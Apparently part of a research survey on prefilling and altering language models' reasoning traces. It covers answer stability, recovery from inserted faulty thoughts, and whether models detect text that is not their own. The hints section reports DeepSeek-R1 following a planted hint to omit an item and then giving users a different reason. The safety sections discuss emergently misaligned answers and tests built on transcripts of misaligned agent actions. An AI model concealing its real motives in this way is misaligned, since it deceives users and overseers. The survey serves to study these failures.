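Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut AIME traces wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a new line of thought, and had the same model continue reasoning from each cut. When the original answer was wrong, the answers from different cuts often disagreed. Using the most common of these answers instead of the original raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 on AIME 2025. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gains were four problems in 2024 and three in 2025.

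As with budget forcing, some of that gain may have come from having more tokens in which to finish. Hammoud and colleagues limited every call to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from late in the trace could run well past the point where the original run had to stop. They also compared a vote over many continuations with a single run, and voting often helps by itself.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, used agreement between continuations as a sign of reliability. They cut each trace at 75%, let the model finish it once more and checked whether the same answer came back. They did this with five models on four sets of math and science problems, counting only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Right answers came back more often in all 20 combinations, though the size of the gap varied. Here are four of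 them, in percent:

| Model | Problems | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 | 22.3 |
| Nemotron3-30B | Brumo 2025 | 75.6 | 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0 | 37.5 |

Iwase and colleagues then gave more weight in a majority vote to answers that the model repeated. The weighted vote typically reached the same top accuracy as an ordinary vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens. But repetition is only weak evidence that a single answer is correct, because gpt-oss-120b also repeated 62% of its wrong AIME answers.

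Right answers can come back more often than wrong ones even if sound reasoning is no more stable than unsound reasoning. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and the cut falls at a fixed token. If a prefix leads to the right answer with probability $p$, the chance of two right endings minus the chance of two wrong ones is $p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$. Averaged over prefixes, this is positive only if the model usually gets the problem right, so right answers would repeat more often than wrong ones only where an ordinary vote already picks the right answer. But Iwase and colleagues found that right answers also came back more often on problems the model usually got wrong. The most likely reason is that a problem has many possible wrong answers, so two wrong endings often give different numbers.

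### Handing the trace to another model

If a different model continues the trace, its accuracy can rise with the length of the prefill, because it receives work it might not have done itself. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning that Travels* by giving traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones, a tenth at a time. On their own, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems and the stronger ones 70% to 84%. With complete traces, the average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

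Shorter prefills show that the weaker models mostly copied the answer from the trace when forced to answer AIME problems without reasoning further. In 94.5% of the cases where they got a problem right, the trace had already stated the answer by the step where they first answered correctly. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer.

That 88% may include problems the weaker model could have solved without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked at 494 prefills that led to a right answer on problems the model had failed without a prefill. None of these prefills had yet revealed the answer. About half supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and half supplied concrete intermediate results. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

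Copying matters less on other tests. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of first successes under forcing came before the answer appeared in the trace, partly because the weaker models had already learned some of the material. A ZebraLogic answer has many parts. The trace typically contained 83% of them by a forced model's first success, but only 38% by the first success of a model that could continue.

Ballon and colleagues found a similar difference between forcing and continuing when the partial trace came from reasoning that had led the original model to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a second model given 20% of such a trace was right 21–34% of the time when forced to answer and 43–68% when allowed to continue reasoning. With 80% of the trace, those ranges fell to 16–25% and 26–50%. A score on transferred reasoning therefore needs to be reported with the mode and prefill length.

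### Refusals and misaligned answers

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps models notice harmful requests, as developers hope. It compared four open-weight models' responses with reasoning on and off, using 2,500 harmful prompts and a larger set of harmless ones. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority label, refusal or compliance, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The labels that changed didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more.

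That range compares reasoning with no reasoning, so it doesn't show where in a trace the decision becomes fixed. To find out, Ri and colleagues cut eight traces per prompt at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight responses as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction that refuse. This is zero when all eight agree and averages 0.875 when each response has a 50% chance of refusing. Even at the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 for every model. An average of 0.2 would result if each prefix led to the same outcome about 94% of the time.

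Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. This follows if the model kept reasoning after the cut. If it had to respond immediately, the agreement shows only that its response at that point was definite, and later reasoning could still have reversed it. They treat a cut at 0% as reasoning switched off, which suggests that the model did have to respond immediately. Their comparison of the model with reasoning on and off supports their broader point more directly.

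A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, tested a model that gives harmful, or misaligned, answers to ordinary questions. The author used 300 questions that the model had answered both well and badly. For each question, the author prefilled the model with one reasoning trace of each kind and sampled four new responses. Traces that had led to a misaligned answer did so again 65.2% of the time, while traces that had led to an aligned answer produced a misaligned one 54.3% of the time. If the trace fully determined the answer, those figures would have been 100% and 0%.

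The post gives the difference as 7.9%, but its table shows 10.9 percentage points. Traces from other questions led to about 70% misaligned answers whichever kind they were, compared with 55.3% with no prefill. Inserting an unrelated trace therefore had a larger effect than the one the experiment was designed to measure. The experiment also covers only one model and excludes responses that reached the token limit. The results are weak evidence that something in the reasoning affects whether the answer is misaligned, and they don't identify what.

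### Does an early answer make the rest decorative?

Forced answers often stop changing long before the reasoning ends. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the model's reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The forced answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of queries that asked the model to choose a tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of math problems.

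Definitions of an early answer also differ. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the first forced answer that matches the final one, and puts 41–52% of reasoning tokens after that point. But a forced answer can match the final one by luck and then change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore separates whether a model can give the right answer at some point from whether it keeps giving it. Even by the stricter test, 65–67% of the thinking in *Concise-9B* (2026) traces that ended correctly came after the forced answer had stopped changing. The share was still 59% in traces that ended wrong, so a model can also settle early on a wrong answer.

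Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the view that the reasoning written after this point has no effect on the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would use a tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the internal state to push the decision the other way, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

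How early the answer can be predicted depends heavily on the question's difficulty, though. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and looked for a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, probes and forced answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answers.

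Even if the answer settles early, the rest of the reasoning may not have been unnecessary. Cutting the trace can't distinguish a check that could have found a mistake but didn't from one that could never find any, because both leave the answer unchanged. Evaluators can also identify the point where the answer settled only in hindsight. In the invented example, 36 led the forced answers at both 20% and 40%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have called the answer settled.

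Later reasoning corrects some answers. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop, they saved about 500 tokens per query but lost up to two percentage points of accuracy, so some of the discarded text had been useful. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where a probe showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. Ri and colleagues found that most swings in the text between refusing and complying had no significant effect on the response. Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87–98% moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

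Models can learn to recognize some of the cases where further reasoning won't help. *Settle* (2026) describes training a model to end its reasoning once its forced answer has become stable. The trained model scored seven points higher than the original did with a 4,096-token limit, and used 7% fewer tokens. This supports stopping early in some cases, but it doesn't show that all reasoning after an early answer contributes nothing.

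A better test of whether a passage is decorative is to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that altering one of Nemotron3-Nano's self-checks moved its confidence in the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. This doesn't show that a check reporting an error would have as little effect. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in the reasoning and let the model continue. On all eight tests, this changed answers more than cutting the reasoning short did, although some of the difference may come from sampling a new ending. Reasoning that a model doesn't need can still affect its answer when that reasoning is wrong.

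## Whether a model recovers from wrong or irrelevant reasoning placed in its output

Lanham and colleagues found that mistakes planted in a model's reasoning often change its answer, but sometimes the model corrects the problem and recovers. To measure recovery, an evaluator runs the same questions with and without bad reasoning inserted in a reasoning block that is left open. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without the inserted text $r$ and $A_r$ is the accuracy with it, the loss is $A_0-A_r$, which is zero for a model that always recovers.

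Recognizing bad reasoning is a different ability from recovering from it. To test recognition, the evaluator shows the model a piece of reasoning and asks whether it helps with the question. A model can correctly identify the reasoning as unhelpful and still follow it when the same text appears in its own output.

### Recognizing an unhelpful thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested both abilities with the same four kinds of text:

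| Kind of thought | Content | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling with nothing about the problem | Combined stock phrases by hand |
| Irrelevant | A solution to a different question | Took a model's reasoning on another test question |
| Misdirecting | A solution to a slightly altered question | Had one model alter the question and others solve it |
| Incorrect | A failed attempt at the right question | Sampled wrong attempts from a small model |

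The experiments used five distilled DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 2,064 questions from five datasets: AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and ARC Challenge (school science questions).

The larger models recognized irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. All five had trouble recognizing incorrect thoughts, and were less accurate at this than at solving the questions. The models had some help in this test, because the prompt specified the fault to look for, such as whether the thought had solved a different question from the one given. A prefill also started the model on the judging task, because otherwise it tended to solve the question instead.

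The models were much worse at recovering. Without an inserted thought, every model averaged above 70% across the datasets. All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would take a score of 75% down to 6%. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered accuracy the most.

Some of this loss may come from where the inserted text ends. A full-length thought ends with an answer, and although the block is still open, the model may be very likely to close it at that point. Even the uninformative thoughts, which contain no mistakes, can end with an answer.

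Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their original length. When irrelevant thoughts were cut to 10%, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest's. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. This gap shrank as the inserted text got longer and disappeared at full length. The larger models were better at recognizing irrelevant thoughts, so their failures don't come from an inability to recognize them.

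The researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts were placed in its output. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the question but made mistakes. The model stopped to reconsider in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to recheck a step within the wrong problem, so counting words like "Wait" as signs of recovery would have misjudged almost all of the failures. Among the successes, the model noticed the mix-up while reasoning in 16 cases, returned to the question only when writing its answer in 9, and guessed correctly in 5.

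An instruction to look for mistakes and correct them changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, though the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. After the other types of inserted thought, it raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

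### Distraction in other models

All of these models date from early 2025. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models, including the later Qwen3 family. For questions that a model could solve, they kept between 0% and 80% of its reasoning, then inserted the opening of its reasoning on an unrelated question. The model had written the distracting text itself, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the failures.

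On questions that all 15 models normally solved every time, they recovered in 74.9% of cases in math and 59.1% in coding. These are some of the individual results, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary math score | Recovery in math | Recovery in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
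| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

The model with the best ordinary math score had the second-worst recovery in math. The larger of the two Qwen3 models recovered less well than the smaller one, but recovery didn't fall with size across the three distilled DeepSeek models, so size doesn't consistently explain the results. Training seems to matter more. In controlled experiments, Li and Goyal found that a model distilled from a teacher with poor recovery also recovered poorly, even when it was trained only on the teacher's correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved recovery after further training on examples had stopped helping.

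Outside evaluators can't run this test on the newest Claude or GPT models, because they can't edit those models' reasoning.

### One bad step in otherwise sound reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery, partly in the same models. They took correct reasoning from nine open-weight models on 600 competition math problems that all nine could solve. They cut it at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and in most conditions changed only the last step before the cut. The change could be a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters or the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times.

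Most models recovered almost every time. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between them, the two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time. Which model had written the trace also mattered little. QwQ-32B recovered 97% to 99% of the time whether it continued its own reasoning or a weaker model's, while the smallest model recovered only 65% to 68% of the time, even when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning.

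A problem counts as recovered if at least five of its eight continuations are right, which makes these results look somewhat better than average accuracy would. If each continuation independently had an 80% chance of being right, about 94% of problems would count as recovered.

Models had trouble with irrelevant reasoning here too. On logic puzzles, adding "Wait" after unrelated reasoning at the 10% point raised recovery by an average of 20.5 points across the models, so average recovery without it must have been below 80%. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step at the same point raised recovery by only 0.9 points, probably because most models were already recovering.

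The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues put the bad thought at the very start, whereas von Recum and colleagues left the model at least some correct work on the actual question, and usually a lot. In that 2026 study, early insertions did more damage than later ones. Yang and colleagues also used much longer insertions and included questions the models couldn't reliably solve.

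To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an insertion expressed doubt about what came before. In ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences did. The share jumped after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in runs that reached the right answer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the whole trace up to the cut without changing its meaning, only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Several of the distilled models also wrote about 60% less. The researchers infer that the rewording removed hesitant phrases and that the models then continued in the more confident style. This is plausible, but paraphrasing replaced the entire prefix while the other changes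 affected one step, so the amount of foreign text may also have contributed.

Recovery can take many extra tokens. QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 16% after a wrong step and by 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph. The smallest model's reasoning grew by 665% after the Wikipedia paragraph. With a tight token limit, an evaluator could record a slow recovery as a failure.

### Wrong calculations and altered digits

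Models without reasoning training often leave even simple errors in place. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In one example, the error is that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user writes this, the model corrects it. When the sentence is in the model's own turn, the model ends its reply there. If $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ are the rates of right final answers in the two conditions, the "blind spot" is

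$$1-\frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Those models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, the largest that Yang and colleagues tested, correctly answered 92% of grade-school math problems when the error was in its own turn and 89% when it was in the user's. The same model often failed to leave an irrelevant line of thought, possibly because a wrong sum conflicts with the numbers beside it, while a coherent discussion of another topic conflicts only with a question much further back.

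A model with a small blind spot can still recover poorly, because both rates can be low. On harder problems with errors from real model output, the same model scored 66% in one condition and 63% in the other. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors. Models caught only 4% to 11% of their own uncorrected errors when the same text came from the user.

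*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to complete a grade-school math solution whose first steps contained one of five kinds of flaw. A wrong calculation reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, but larger models' accuracy fell far less. Changes of unit, such as minutes to seconds, still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. Superfluous remarks lowered even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6%, which isn't surprising, since the correct solution was still there between the remarks. Larger models do better with wrong arithmetic, but not necessarily with an irrelevant train of thought.

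Some errors are much harder to check. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered results in correct reasoning and showed the altered reasoning to models as "your previous thought". In one case, they changed a single digit in the 15-digit product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and reached two correct partial results, but then added them wrongly and got exactly the altered product.

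For word problems with one altered digit, the measure runs from 0.5, when the model never adopts the altered digit, to 1, when it always does. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, meaning it adopted the digit in about a third of cases, and o3-mini scored 0.5. These figures come from only six problems. The altered reasoning was in the user's message rather than prefilled, so the results may not apply to text in the model's own reasoning block.

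As one remedy, Cui and colleagues prefilled the model's answer with a statement that its earlier thinking was wrong and that it should start over. On the word problems, this brought DeepSeek-R1 down from 1 to 0.5. On multiplication, the model did worse with this prefill than with no remedy.

### Hints in the reasoning, and whether models mention them

An inserted thought can also steer the answer to a question that has no single right answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared in the answer, and inserted a hint in the reasoning to leave that item out. The reason given in the hint was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (for example, that pseudoscientific groups had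 misused Einstein's name).

When the item was missing, the researchers asked the model why. An explanation counted as naming the hint only if it gave the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Named extreme hint | Named plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
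| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The extreme hints, which gave an absurd reason for leaving the item out, reduced how often it appeared by 73 to 92 percentage points. The plausible hints reduced it by 56 to 93 points. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme hints more often than the plausible ones, possibly because the extreme hints were more forceful and repeated the order to leave the item out.

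The models usually gave other reasons for the omission, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues interpret this as concealment, and in one printed example DeepSeek-R1 plans in its reasoning to hide the motive. But the system prompt in their sample conversations told the model that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. If the main experiment used the same prompt, it may have discouraged the models from naming the hint.

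The rates may also be too low because of which runs they count. According to the method description, the researchers asked only when the answer had changed, but the results count all 30,000 runs with a hint. If those include lists that still contained the item, DeepSeek-R1 could have named the plausible hint in as many as 63% of the cases where it left the item out.

In a single case study, DeepSeek-R1's explanation for an omission depended on where the hint was placed. With the hint in the user's message, the explanation was that the user had asked for the omission. With the hint in the reasoning, the model treated the omission as its own decision and then gave the user a different reason for it. Following such a hint isn't a failure to correct an error. Whether a model resists a prefill that contradicts its own preferences is also a separate question.

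### Training models to recover

Models recover better when their training data includes errors and corrections. Tsui found that words such as "Wait" and "However" are almost absent from the data used to train ordinary chat models, while a typical example in two large reasoning datasets contains 30 to 170 of them. Fine-tuning a chat model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on math problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about math.

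A more direct method is to train the model to continue from a mistake. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model almost always solved and collected its rare failures. They cut each failed attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, then used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that reached the right answer. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%.

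They then tested the original and trained models on 131 questions, with the first 30% of one of the model's own wrong or right responses as the prefill:

| Model | No prefill | After a wrong start | After a right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on failed starts | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

The trained model lost less after a wrong start and gained less from a right one. It seems to have learned not only to tell good reasoning from bad, but also to rely less on any reasoning already in its output. Ordinary reinforcement learning on new, moderately difficult problems raised benchmark accuracy almost as much, but the resulting model lost 16.9 points after a wrong start, more than the original model did.

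In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on problems whose solutions began with a wrong step. On 100 new problems with such a step, it solved 24%, while a model trained without the wrong steps solved 19%. Both solved 41% of the unaltered problems. A five-point difference on 100 problems could easily be chance. They also conclude that ordinary training made the model easier to mislead, but their evidence is a difference of one problem. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses a related method, turning a model's failed attempts into examples that contain the mistake and its correction.

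### Weak self-correction or reasonable trust

A model that continues a wrong line of reasoning may be poor at correcting itself, or it may be relying on earlier reasoning, which is normally its own and sound. Rechecking every step would take many tokens and could overturn right answers, as appending "Wait" sometimes did in budget forcing. A test in which every trace contains an error doesn't reveal these drawbacks, because a model that distrusted all earlier reasoning would do well on it.

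The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If a share $w$ of starts is right, the original model's accuracy is $70.3w+38.3(1-w)$ and the trained model's is $65.5w+46.9(1-w)$. The two are equal at $w\approx 0.64$, so on these questions the original model's greater reliance on its earlier reasoning would make it more accurate than the trained model if more than about 64% of starts were right.

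Trust in the prefilled reasoning explains some failures better than others. Checking a 15-digit product means redoing a long multiplication, so accepting it could be sensible. But DeepSeek-R1 did redo the multiplication and still wrote down the altered result, which looks more like a failed check than a decision to save effort. To spot an irrelevant thought, a model only has to compare it with the question, and the larger models did this almost perfectly when asked. Their failure to do it unprompted is better evidence of weak self-correction.

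Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three models correct solutions to AIME problems. The models sometimes disregarded the solutions, kept reasoning and reached a wrong answer.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by giving the model right and wrong versions of the same step, with some errors that are easy to check and others that are hard. A model with reasonable trust would keep the right steps and fix the easy errors, though it might miss some of the hard ones. A model that also continues from the easy errors has trouble correcting itself.

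## Whether a model can tell that the prefix is not its own

A model that continues from a bad prefix may be treating it as its own earlier reasoning. If the model can detect that someone else wrote the prefix, it may discard the prefix or behave more carefully than usual, and the test then measures how the model handles text it didn't write. This matters most in safety testing, because a model that rejects a harmful prefix for this reason can look safer than it would be if it had written the harmful text itself.

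Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish text that someone inserted or edited in its turns from text it produced in the current conversation. If an evaluator inserts exactly what the model would have written, the model has no difference to detect. Otherwise it can use clues in the text, such as wording, opinions or formatting, or compare the text with what it was about to write.

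### Detection, resistance and unprompted remarks

A model shows detection if, when asked, it identifies a prefill as not its own. It shows resistance if its continuation departs from the prefill's direction. It may also mention the insertion without being asked.

A model can do any of these without the others. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prefill praises color-coded folders and stops mid-sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 finishes the sentence, then writes that it would actually lean toward text labels. The model resists the prefill, but nothing in its reply indicates that it thought someone else wrote the opening.

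Measuring detection requires untouched text as well as inserted text. Let $D$ be the share of inserted texts that the model disowns and $F$ the share of its own texts that it disowns by mistake. Balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{D+(1-F)}{2}$$

A model that disowns everything has $D=1$ and $F=1$, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### A test with harmless preferences

Harmful text is a poor test of whether a model can tell that a prefix is not its own, because the model may refuse to continue it due to its content. Wang and colleagues therefore used everyday choices, such as whether to spend a weekend in the countryside or the city. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, of which 1,527 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. They put each question to the tested model in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this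 left 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test. Because each model has its own set of questions, scores aren't directly comparable between models.

The researchers inserted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. For each question, one version argued for the option the model normally preferred and another argued against it. In the main test, the model had written these texts itself after being told which side to argue. They were still off-policy, because the model wouldn't have written them if given only the question.

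After responding, the model was told that someone might have tampered with its turns and had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. When the inserted text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted. It never answered "not me" about its own untouched text, so these rates correspond to a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%.

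Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time, counting replies that only hedged as resistance. Without a prefill, it had chosen the same option all seven times, so the inserted reasoning overturned a stable preference about half the time.

Detection depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. Under the strongest elicitation, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning. Letting the model reason before answering improved detection in all three places, as did a longer question that explained how prefilling works and which signs to look for. Either change raised balanced accuracy for earlier replies from near chance to about 70%. Asking only whether the model had written every word of its turns led to lower detection than the standard question.

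A system prompt warning the model about possible insertions raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. When its earlier reply had not been tampered with, the warned model still departed from what it had said in 12% of cases, compared with 1% without the warning.

The 95% figure also doesn't establish how well Claude would detect an insertion in its actual reasoning, because for Claude models the researchers had to type the thinking tag and the partial reasoning into the visible answer. Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging inserted reasoning cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible tag. But the printed examples of untouched responses in this condition also contain the tag. If all the untouched responses do, the model can't have used the tag to tell the two groups apart, and its explanation is wrong.

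### When detection and resistance come apart

Combining the two measures gives four possible outcomes. These are the approximate shares for Opus 4.5 in percent, when the text argued against its preference. Wang and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the outer two follow from the overall detection rates:

| Place of insertion | Detected and resisted | Resisted only | Detected only | Neither |
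|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24 | 25 | 11 | 40 |
| Start of the answer | 7 | 12 | 28 | 53 |
| Complete earlier reply | 5 | 28 | 4 | 63 |

When the prefill was at the start of the answer, the model usually followed it, even in cases where it later called the text foreign. Detection and resistance look unrelated there, because the table shows both in about 7% of cases, the share expected if they were independent. For inserted reasoning, both occurred in 24% of cases, compared with about 17% expected under independence, so the two go together to some extent.

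Some of that overlap may arise because the researchers asked about tampering only after the model had finished its reply. A model that has argued for saltwater aquariums and then chosen freshwater can detect the contradiction in its own turn. Opus 4.5 gave this reason in one case. When it could explain why it flagged earlier replies, half of its explanations cited such a contradiction. Resistance can therefore cause detection, even if the model had not detected the tampering while writing.

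In most of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted the prefix, it did not mention that text had been inserted. In 63% of the resisted continuations, it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before changing its position. In 40%, it wrote its usual answer without acknowledging the earlier one. In about 27%, it openly corrected the earlier text, but this includes cases in which it accepted the text as its own mistake. These categories overlap.

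### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

To find out what the models respond to, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions while keeping the position and the arguments the same. The rewording multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect an insertion by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to one of 54%. It multiplied the odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 by 23. Once the analysis accounted for differences between questions, the rewording had no clear effect on how often Opus 4.5 resisted.

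By contrast, arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model, but the odds of detection by less than 2 in the Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception because its detection depended on the position, not the style.

The large effect on resistance is partly a result of how resistance is measured. A model that ignored every insertion and always gave its usual answer would count as resisting all the arguments against its preference and none of the arguments for it. The small effect of style is more informative. Wang and colleagues also tested questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently. The weaker its preference, the less often it resisted, while detection stayed about the same. Resistance seems to come mostly from the model's tendency to give its usual answer, which doesn't depend on knowing where the text came from.

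A second set of 331 questions covered ethics and goals such as gaining power. Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted reasoning 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell from 67% to 53%. The model often stopped abruptly with a "wait" or "hold on", but it almost never disowned the text. Instead, it treated the question as a leading one or called the earlier position its own overthinking.

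A model can also have a low detection rate because the inserted text is too similar to its own. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected the ordinary insertions. The researchers then rewrote the insertions in capitals, in pirate dialect and in a babyish internet style known as uwu. Gemma detected 1% of the insertions in capitals, 33% in pirate dialect and 96% in uwu. DeepSeek V3 still detected only 7.5% of the uwu insertions.

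### Agents' transcripts

A model's awareness that it did not write the earlier text matters more in long transcripts where it works as an agent, with tools and several earlier turns. Some safety tests give a model a history of misaligned actions and check whether it continues them. Wang and colleagues added a question about authorship to one such test, built from 500 synthetic transcripts. Opus 4.5 said it had not written the earlier turns 88% of the time.

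This test has no control, because researchers can't easily get Opus 4.5 to produce comparable misconduct by itself. Without such transcripts, $F$ is unknown. A model that disowns any behavior it disapproves of could reach 88% without being able to recognize its own text. This is plausible because in another of their tests, which used software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

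For harmless transcripts, the researchers did have controls. Six models produced transcripts of coding work, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and each model then judged its own and other models' work. (For the Claude models, the comparison left out transcripts by other Claude models.) These are some of the balanced accuracies, in percent. The plain question asks whether the model generated the earlier messages or someone inserted them, and the detailed one also lists signs of insertion:

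| Model | Coding, plain question | Coding, detailed question | Chat, plain question | Chat, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

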